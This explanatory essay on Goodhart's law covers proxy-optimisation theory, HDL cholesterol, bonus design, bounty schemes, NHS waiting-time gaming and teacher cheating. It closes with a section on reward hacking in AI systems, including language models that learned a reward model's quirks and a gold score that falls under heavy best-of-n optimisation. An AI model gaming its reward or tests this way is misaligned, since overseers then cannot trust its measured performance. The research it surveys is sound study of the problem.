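The theorem alone does not show that anything bad happens. In another of Neth's examples, the value of a state is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy drives x to its minimum, which is the best result because a unit of resources adds twice as much value when spent on y. The case against pushing a proxy also needs the premise that it is bad for the features the proxy leaves out to be at their minimum.

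Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition on the goal and the resources that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, the states that are worth at least that much and that the resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds, must form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction without running out of resources or dropping below the chosen level. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds when extra resources spent on each feature do less and less good, and eventually almost none.

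Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, optimising the proxy would lead to about (4.32, −10), which has a value of −5.68. Happiness would have risen by only 0.07 in exchange for a ten-unit drop in beauty.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the result depends so heavily on the proviso about lower bounds. In the example, compactness holds wherever the world starts, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. To decide whether to push a proxy, a person needs to know how bad the omitted features can get.

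The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If no state can be worse than some level, all feasible states are worth at least that much, and without lower bounds the feasible states extend downwards without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which keeps all values between 0 and 1 and ranks the states as before. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to a corner, but Compactness now fails. It is hard to believe that a change of scale alone could remove the explanation for the harm.

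Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about arbitrarily large losses, which are impossible on a scale with a floor. But an ordinary loss is enough to worry most decision makers, and their website example ends with one. Because squaring makes large negative numbers count as much as large positive ones, the site's total would end at 14.1 even if diversity and well-being could fall far below zero.

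Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that is best by the goal, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, it implies that fully optimising the proxy does not reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It implies that full optimisation leads to a worse state than the present one.

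These conditions distinguish the two cases that Compactness does not distinguish. Minimal Balance holds in both, because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds for the world at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails for the world at (2, 2). The change of scale affects neither condition, because both depend only on how the states are ranked.

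Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed pot, where a reasonable settlement would not leave everyone absent from the bargaining with nothing. The comparison is suggestive at best, because features have no claim to a share, and in the example with x + 2y the best allocation gives one feature nothing.

Actual Balance is more useful in practice. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already fixes where the omitted features end up, but it gives people a question they can answer. The household can imagine that something its score leaves out is as bad as possible and the commute is as good as possible, then ask whether it would rather stay where it is. It would surely stay if the noise would make sleep impossible, but it might well move if it would only lose the view from the kitchen window. Neth's example is a university department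 that counts publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing it, the department should expect to end up worse off.

The answer to the same question can also favour the proxy. After a flood, a relief agency that maximises tonnes of food delivered ignores taste and variety. People who have nothing to eat may still be far better off with unlimited quantities of the dullest food. In that case, Actual Balance fails and the agency can keep maximising tonnage.

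### Two measures of loss

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss*, the regret from fully optimising the proxy, is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state that the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of that final state. The values below are for the example and assume that the optimiser uses up the spare resources before it takes anything from beauty.

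| Starting state | Value at the start | Value once spare resources run out | Value at the end | Actual proxy loss | Ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6.00 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| (2, 2) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 |

Ideal loss can never be smaller than actual loss, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting one. Ideal loss is also the most value worth giving up to find and pursue the true goal. In this example, giving up anything less than 2.40 units of value to find and pursue x + y would be better than maximising happiness alone. That holds for both starting points, but someone who starts at (2, 2) and compares the result only with the past will see a gain of 0.25 and may not look for anything better.

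### What the model leaves out

These results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Optimising a proxy might help for years before it does harm, or it might do harm from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a wasteful machine could destroy a great deal of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They also show that small enough improvements in the proxy improve the goal too, if the machine wastes nothing and the proxy covers the features where resources currently do the most good. Many proxies probably cover those features when people adopt them, which would explain why early results can be so encouraging.

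The basic model also contains no uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, and the theorem still holds. But the goal can then no longer depend on how features vary together. For example, a household may mind noise much more on nights before an early start, and an average noise level leaves that out.

In the model, only the optimiser changes the world, and nobody exploits the proxy or works against it. In reality, outside forces can also help. For example, building regulations may stop a landlord from renting out a flat with very thin walls, which in effect raises the lower bound on quiet. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcomes but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

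Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern without assuming a list of features. In their model, an agent chooses among policies using a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. Optimising an arbitrary reward usually leads to a nearly worthless outcome, while an agent that acts in ignorance does little damage, because it takes skill to change the world very much. They prove that a highly capable agent will do worse than the ignorant one unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Yet even with very little information, there is a reward that brings some benefit if the optimisation pressure is low enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

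The main theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Someone who was miserable in a flat above one nightclub can make a good guess about living above another. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still doesn't help predict the value of another. People would therefore probably have to specify less than the model implies.

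### A complete list with the wrong weights

Optimising a proxy can cause harm even when the proxy leaves nothing out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with every feature in the goal but trade the features off at different rates than the goal does. Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can improve unless another gets worse. But for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads to that point or very close to it. In their restaurant example, an agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

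Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but acknowledge that this does not make them likely. In Neth's example, serious harm would take a very large mistake. Optimising a proxy that counts both features but gives happiness double weight leads to about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47, only 0.17 less than the best state. Beauty falls to zero only when happiness has nineteen times its weight. A complete list with crude weights therefore does much better here than a perfect measure of happiness alone. This is because the amount of beauty given up for each extra unit of happiness rises steeply. If each unit of happiness always meant giving up exactly one unit of beauty, optimising a sum of the two with slightly unequal weights would put all the resources into one of them, a poor result for anyone who wants some of both.

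Cross and colleagues also show that one large mistake, like a typing error in the property listings, can make a proxy select a bad option even when it is right about most of the others. In their example, a railway junction has two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains run straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns, and 0 to the setting that causes a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash will select the crash.

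A limit on the *largest* error is much more reassuring. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the goal for every available option, it can overrate the selected option by at most 0.05 and underrate the best one by at most 0.05, so regret cannot exceed 0.1. But a harder search usually brings in options that nobody considered when checking the proxy, and the limit may not hold for them.

### Outside the familiar range

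The extremal effect comes from such unfamiliar options. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, a simplified rule may fit ordinary cases well but fail beyond them because it left something out. In the second, the relationship itself may change. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the highest readings no longer match the damage.

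A medical example is HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein particles, which carry it from the body's tissues to the liver. People with more of it tend to have less heart disease, and it became known as "good cholesterol". *High density lipoprotein* (Dastmalchi, German and Taub, 2023) reports that each additional milligram per decilitre of blood is associated with 4.7% lower cardiovascular mortality in women and 3.7% lower in men. Extending that rule from 50 to 100 milligrams per decilitre would imply a reduction of about 91% for women.

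The rule fails long before that. Large observational studies have found higher mortality above roughly 90 in women and 70 in men. Dastmalchi and colleagues report that people with very high levels are thought to have particles that work poorly. The standard blood test measures how much cholesterol the particles contain, which is a poor guide to how well they remove it from the tissues.

Suppose an insurer wants healthy customers and accepts only those with the highest HDL readings. It would probably do worse than one that accepted people with moderately good readings, and a more precise blood test would not help. The evidence is observational, so it does not prove that very high HDL makes people ill. But the insurer is only choosing among people as they are, so it ends up with the less healthy customers whatever the cause.

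### Moving the measure without moving the goal

A doctor who wants to *raise* a patient's HDL needs to know why high HDL is correlated with fewer heart attacks. The correlation suggested that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks, so drug companies developed medicines to do it. Most of these also lower LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, which makes it hard to tell whether any benefit comes from the higher HDL. Dalcetrapib has almost no effect on LDL, which is why *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* calls it "the purest test of the 'HDL hypothesis'".

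The trial compared dalcetrapib with a placebo in 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, and followed them for a median of 31 months. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that HDL rose by 31–40% on dalcetrapib and 4–11% on the placebo. The drug raised HDL as intended but had no effect on cardiovascular events. The extremal effect probably doesn't explain this, because the average HDL level on the drug was still below 70. Another drug in this class, anacetrapib, did reduce cardiovascular events, but Dastmalchi and colleagues report that later studies attributed this mainly to its effect on LDL and related particles.

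In a causal Goodhart effect, an intervention changes the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways this can happen. In the simplest, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the marks. Someone can also act on a step between the goal and the measure, which raises the measure and leaves the goal where it was. Or the intervention may act on a shared cause of both. For example, a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two different tests, but the marks on one will then be a weaker guide to the marks on the other. In that case the goal may well improve, though pushing further can bring smaller and smaller gains.

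There are two main explanations for the HDL result. *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* describes genetic studies and trials that suggest HDL cholesterol is merely a marker of other problems. If so, raising it would not fix those problems. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* raises the possibility that the drugs increased the wrong kinds of particle, including some associated with a higher risk of heart disease, and may have hindered the removal of cholesterol through the liver. In that case, HDL particles might still protect people, and the mistake was to judge them by how much cholesterol they contain.

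The two explanations have different consequences for research. If HDL is only a marker, companies should stop trying to raise it. If the problem lies in the type of particle, they need a measure of how well the particles work and a drug that improves it. Doctors can still use a low reading to estimate a patient's risk, as the standard American risk calculator does, because estimating risk does not change the patient's cholesterol.

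## What happens when the people being measured can respond?

Unlike cholesterol, people can learn which number others judge them by and change what they do. Whether this helps or harms the goal depends on how they raise the number and what they neglect in the process.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier economic models mostly treated a job as a single task. In those models, a bonus makes people work harder, and its main drawback is that their pay depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the worker divides time among them.

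A teacher has ten hours to spend. She spends x hours on basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and y hours on curiosity and clear writing, which nobody measures. Suppose the value of her work is √(xy), so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other.

Under flat pay she gains nothing by favouring either task, so she splits her time as the school asks. The best split is an even one, worth √(5 × 5) = 5. Now the school adds a bonus for test results. An hour on writing is as tiring as an hour on basic skills but earns nothing extra, so she moves all ten hours to basic skills. The value of her work drops to √(10 × 0) = 0. A bigger bonus might persuade her to work fourteen hours, but with no time spent on writing, her work would still be worth 0.

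If teaching writing and teaching basic skills are equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for one is enough to decide where a teacher spends her next hour. She will do some of each only if both pay the same. The school cannot pay a bonus for writing because it cannot measure it, so if it wants her to teach both, it cannot pay one for basic skills either.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this result for a homeowner who hires a builder. If the job is worthless without some unmeasurable quality, such as attention to detail, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. They use it to explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through,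 which would cancel any agreed deadline.

The result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point, which for the teacher in the example is ten hours. The value also falls all the way to zero only because she is indifferent between the two tasks. If professional pride keeps her at two hours of writing whatever the school pays, the value under the bonus is √(8 × 2) = 4. If the bonus also lengthens her week to sixteen hours, the value is √(14 × 2), or about 5.3, which is more than under flat pay, though the school has to pay for the extra effort. If the two tasks were interchangeable, with a value of x + y, dropping one of them would not matter.

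### How strong a bonus should be

For less extreme cases there is a formula. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder the worker finds additional effort on one task after doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the worker does more of it. If the measure is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the best rate for the bonus is

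B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

Suppose extra effort is worth 1 on either task. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the bonus rate should be 0.5. If the ratio is 1, as it is when only total hours matter to the worker, the rate should be 0. If the ratio is one half but the unmeasured task is worth three times as much, the formula gives −0.5, a penalty for good results. Workers can usually lower their results without effort, so in practice the best choice is no bonus.

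Sometimes doing one task makes the other easier. For example, pupils who can read fluently may be easier to teach to write. In such cases C₁₂ is negative, and the best rate is higher than the value of the measured work alone. An inexact measure reduces the best rate if the worker dislikes risk.

The theory also suggests ways to make a strong bonus safe. An employer can measure the neglected task too, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. The employer can also divide the tasks between people. If two teachers with ten hours each split their time evenly under flat pay, the total value is √(10 × 10) = 10. If they specialise instead, with only the basic-skills teacher on a bonus, the value is still 10 for the same hours, and it rises to √(14 × 10), or about 11.8, if the bonus raises her hours to fourteen.

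Another option is to let the worker own the result that nobody can measure. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they keep at least 90% of each additional sale, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Franchisees also lose part of their own investment if they let a restaurant run down, unlike salaried managers. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows what would have happened if the salaried managers or sales staff had received large bonuses.

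### Cobras and rats

People can also raise a number without doing the work it is supposed to measure. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to the statewide test to improve her performance rating.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial effect by where the motive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, other people already have their own goals and exploit a measure they know the decision maker will use. The letting agent who quotes the driving time at five in the morning is an example. If he does this only for the flats that pay him the most commission, those flats will rise to the top when the household sorts by commute, and its search will select for his commission. A correction for honest errors would not help much, because these errors are concentrated on the flats he most wants to let.

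In a *cobra effect*, the decision maker creates the motive by offering a reward, such as the relocation agent's bonus for every minute under thirty. The agent might time the journey to the edge of the office car park, which nobody thought to rule out. Or she might search much harder than the household would have and come back with the storeroom above the station. Manheim and Garrabrant count both as cobra effects, although only the first involves trickery.

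The name comes from a story about colonial India. The British supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the government cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call the story "supposed". The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it through newspapers and government records. The Madras Presidency paid for more than 1.25 million dead snakes in a year, then cut the reward in May 1873. That September the *Morning Advertiser* mentioned an allegation that people had bred cobras for the money, but pointed out that the supply of wild ones to catch seemed unlimited. In 1877 the Bombay government argued, without citing a case, that higher rewards would encourage breeding. When it consulted the Bombay Natural History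 Society ten years later, the secretary called breeding "highly improbable" and said that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement.

There is no direct evidence for the story that people bred snakes to collect bounties. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record from the period of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The society rescues snakes and opposes killing them, so it is not neutral, and some of its evidence is weaker than it suggests. For example, it emphasises the opinion of Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who thought breeding snakes would never be profitable. But Fayrer wanted more bounties, which gave him a reason to dismiss the concern.

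The documented problem in India was more ordinary. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), Dr Edward Nicholson tested a reward of 8 annas per cobra in Bangalore in 1873. Some villagers brought as many as twenty at a time. He cut the rate to 3 annas and received far fewer. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the number of cobras, and that with a high one people would fetch them from distant places and keep them alive "until required for the market". Bangalore would then have nearly as many cobras as before, at unlimited expense. This was also a forecast, but Nicholson had run the scheme and seen how people responded to the price.

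A similar story about rats has better evidence. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague and paid people to kill rats. The historian Michael Vann found the daily totals in a French archive, and they rose from about 500 to more than 20,000 at one point. City hall did not want to receive thousands of dead rats, so it paid for tails. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann says that after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. They discovered rat farms in suburban villages, and later a black market that supplied Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

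Some people cut the tails off live rats, so the number of tails collected no longer showed how many rats had died. Others farmed rats, and killing those rats did not make the city safer, even if the farmers killed every one. The case shows that people will farm a pest for a bounty, but not that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty.

### Waiting times in England

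Hospitals are a better place to compare good and bad responses because they record much more than the target. In 2001 the British government began rating hospitals in England from zero to three stars each year, and it later extended the ratings to ambulance services and other health organisations. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them about waiting times. The government published the results, and managers of zero-star organisations could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

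Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so managers had a reason to hold back. A sensible director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. A fixed target avoids this *ratchet effect* but doesn't reward anyone for exceeding it. For example, a hospital that must see every patient within four hours could let a one-hour wait grow to three without hurting its rating.

The reported improvements in England were large. The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) found that every hospital trust had reduced the time patients spent in its emergency department since 2002. The share who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had been instructed since 1996 to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the star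 ratings included ambulance services, even the worst one reported nearly 70%.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the four countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the eight-minute target. England was the only country to meet the target, and also the only one to tie it to a public rating. So the target had little effect by itself, and the threat to reputations probably made the difference. But much of the data came from the organisations whose reputations were threatened, so it is unclear from this comparison how much sooner the ambulances arrived.

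Some ambulances plainly did not arrive as soon as the records claimed. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In an honest record, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but in some cases there was a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. In spot checks at 41 hospital trusts, auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. They found errors in at least one indicator at nineteen, but many of these may have been honest mistakes.

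Other responses harmed patients even though the records were accurate. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Like the teacher, the hospital did real work to meet its target but neglected work that wasn't measured. There were also strong allegations that some ambulance services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would have shortened average response times at the expense of rural patients.

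Bevan and Hood call nearly all of this "gaming", along with several tricks in emergency departments. Some hospitals brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others met a separate target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. The extra staff did shorten waits while they were there, but renaming the trolleys did nothing for patients. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of them was genuine.

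### Looking for the side effects

The clearest challenge to that gloomy picture is *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), in which Kelman and Friedman examined the four-hour emergency target with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They separated two kinds of harm that Bevan and Hood had grouped together: *effort substitution*, doing less of what nobody measures, and *gaming*, making measured performance look better than it is. Kelman and Friedman found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted.

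An earlier paper, *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007), tested whether hospitals made a special effort only while officials were watching. It studied a series of short periods in which the government offered hospitals extra rewards. Performance improved before, during and after these periods, as one would expect if hospitals had invested in better organisation. This pattern is hard to explain if they had only borrowed staff for a few weeks. The paper also found little sign that other kinds of care had suffered.

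These findings conflict with Bevan and Hood's less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood collected known incidents from several targets, and their worst cases concern eye appointments and ambulance records. Kelman and Friedman tested for a general pattern across all hospitals under a single target. A dozen hospitals could have kept patients waiting in ambulances without changing the national pattern much, and a list of incidents cannot show how a typical hospital behaved. Bevan himself argued in a *BMJ* debate that targets had brought real improvements in care (*Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan, 2009).

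In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues used a better comparison group, Scotland. They studied waiting times for planned operations, for which England imposed a maximum wait of 18 months in 2001 and lowered it in steps to 6 months by the end of 2005. Scotland's limit stayed at 12 months until England's had fallen to the same level, but Scotland did not publish figures for each hospital or threaten managers in the same way. They compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland, so that any trend common to both countries cancelled out.

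The English targets shortened waits by 13 days on average, and by much more for the patients who had been waiting longest. Hospitals treated more planned patients, with no apparent reduction in emergency care and no decline in the measures of quality. But Propper and colleagues also found signs that hospitals had manipulated the lists by suspending or removing some patients. On the available measures, this did not harm the patients' health. Considering only the faster treatment or only the misleading lists would therefore give the wrong impression of the targets' effects.

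### A spike at four hours

A cluster of results just inside a limit usually looks suspicious. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites figures showing that 66% of emergency patients who were admitted to hospital left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline, compared with 21% of all emergency patients. The deadline clearly affected decisions, but that does not mean patients were worse off.

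Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this cluster to find out. With records from 2011 to 2013, they estimated how long patients would have waited without a deadline and compared this with their actual waits. They then compared treatment and deaths, adjusting for the patients the deadline had moved across the four-hour mark. They estimate that the deadline shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8%.

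The time target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end the recorded wait, because these patients used hardly any further resources. The government's payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, which altered records could not have caused.

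To find out why deaths fell, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by the severity of their condition and by how crowded the wards were. The deadline shortened waits by different amounts depending on severity, but affected the chance of admission about equally. Crowding changed the deadline's effect on admissions but hardly changed its effect on waits. The fall in deaths varied with severity and not with crowding, which suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives.

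A 14% reduction is large for a change of 19 minutes. The estimate assumes that staff did not selectively rush healthier patients through before the deadline. Gruber and colleagues found no difference in recorded patient characteristics, but doctors can see things about a patient that the records don't contain. Even if the true benefit is smaller, the cluster at four hours is only weak evidence that the target failed.

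### Test scores in Chicago

Careful evidence of falsified data comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago. They searched for classrooms with both a sudden jump in scores that disappeared the following year and an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils. A good teacher can also produce a jump, but the pupils should keep much of what they learned and should not all make the same mistakes.

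Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to quite small changes in incentives. In 2002 the school system gave them a chance to check their method by retesting selected classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had identified as suspicious, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns mostly kept their gains. The method could therefore distinguish good teaching from cheating.

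Scores rose across Chicago after the district introduced penalties for poor results in 1996, and cheating in one classroom out of twenty cannot explain a citywide rise. In a separate 2005 paper, Jacob found that pupils did much better on the test that carried the penalties but showed no comparable improvement on a state test that did not. Most of the gain therefore seems to have been skill at one particular test. Teachers also spent less effort on science and social studies, which mattered less to the district.

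National results were more encouraging. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to hold schools responsible for test scores. Thomas Dee and Jacob compared states that already had such a system with states that did not. They used a national test on which schools had nothing to gain or lose, so any improvement was more likely to reflect real learning than drilling or cheating. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no improvement in reading.

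### Windscreens and AI tokens

The economist Edward Lazear studied records from Safelite, an American firm that replaces car windscreens. In the 1990s it changed from hourly wages to payment per windscreen, and output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this increase came from the same people doing more, and much of the rest from changes in who joined and stayed. The work was unusually well suited to a strong bonus because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or breaks, and the company could trace it to the installer, who had to replace it without extra pay. Installers therefore had a financial incentive for quality as well as output, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends.

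In 2026 journalists reported on a measure with none of these protections. Some technology companies had begun to rank employees on internal leaderboards by their use of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. A token count measures what goes into the work, not what comes out. An employee can raise it with almost no effort by leaving a program to work on something pointless overnight, at the company's expense. A leaderboard might work for a month or two if managers only want reluctant staff to try the tools. But if they treat a high count as a sign of productivity, they reward wasteful use as much as useful work. The reports are anecdotal, though, and a leaderboard cannot show how much of the usage was useful.

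### How common is each outcome?

The studies with usable measures give a mixed picture, and most targets produced more than one outcome.

| Target | Real improvement | Effort diverted | False or altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments, England | Shorter waits, fewer deaths | No general pattern found | No general pattern found, some incidents |
| Planned operations, England | 13 days shorter on average | None found | Some patients removed from lists |
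| Ambulances, England | Probably some, amount unknown | Alleged in rural areas | A third of services |
| School tests, Chicago | Little on a separate test | Away from science and social studies | At least 4–5% of classrooms a year |

Real improvement is therefore common, at least where people agreed that performance was poor and could do something about it. General diversion of effort is less common than one might expect from the theory. Usually a minority falsify figures, ranging from 3 of 41 hospital trusts to a third of ambulance services. Bevan and Hood suggest that falsification may spread as honest managers see others get good ratings for altered figures and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The cases were not chosen at random, so none of these numbers is a rate for targets in general.

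Famous failures are an even worse guide to how often targets lead to fraud. Kerr and Campbell chose their examples to illustrate a problem, and journalists are more likely to write about people breeding rats for a bounty than about a hospital where waits got shorter. Suppose that people falsify the figures for 50 out of 1,000 targets, and that newspapers report on half of those 50 but only 1% of the rest. Readers will hear about 25 targets with falsified figures and about 10 without, so more than 70% of the targets they know about will involve fraud, when the true share is 5%.

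There is also a bias toward undercounting, because successful falsification goes unnoticed. Jacob and Levitt call their estimate a minimum, since their method would have missed a teacher who changed only a few answers. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody audited the English figures systematically and that much of the evidence of gaming came to light by chance. Ministers who had promised shorter waits had little reason to look for gaming.

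Diverted effort is probably the hardest to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory concerns work that nobody measures, but researchers can look for neglect only in work that somebody has recorded. Propper and colleagues could check emergency admissions and lengths of stay because hospitals keep those figures. The harm to the eye patients was discovered because staff had filled in incident forms. There is no such record when staff hurry a conversation with a frightened patient or a teacher stops asking open questions.

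## What do AI systems show about badly specified goals?

Researchers can repeat an experiment on AI systems many times under different amounts of optimisation pressure, which they can't do with a historical case like Hanoi's rat bounty. They can define the proxy exactly, optimise each copy of a system a little harder than the last, and check the results against a separate measure of the goal. The evidence has limits because software, unlike people, has no professional pride and can't be dismissed for cheating. But it isolates the effect of optimisation pressure much better than records from hospitals or schools.

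### Rewards and reward models

In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores each of a system's outputs with a number called the *reward*, and adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a computer game, the reward can be the points scored. No formula measures whether an answer to a question is helpful, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second system, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. They then use the reward model's score as the reward, which makes the reward a proxy for what people prefer, based on a finite number of comparisons.

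*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward or test in ways the designers did not intend. It does not take much sophistication. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins repeatedly. OpenAI had built a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, but it unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training on those scores made the models mention such creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

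### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Using human judges would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the goal. This model judged pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of its judgements. The answers came from language models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now long out of date.

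Their simplest way of optimising was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers to the same question and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The household searches property listings in the same way. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, and moderate pressure can work very well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions a web-browsing system that did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

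With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is highest at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Past the peak, the gain falls gradually because d grows slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, it would keep about 91% of its gain at 60,000 and lose it all at around 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

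If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would have kept rising, like the value of the household's chosen flat. Because the score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another Goodhart effect was at work. More training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

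The gold model is only a model of human preferences, so the experiment cannot show when a human reader would have noticed the answers getting worse.

### What later experiments changed

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite right answers. Standard best-of-n again produced a rise and then a fall, this time in the share of correct answers. A more cautious selection rule kept improving as n grew, so the fall depends on how the system selects an answer as well as on how many it considers.

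*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as optimisation pressure increases. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell which is happening.

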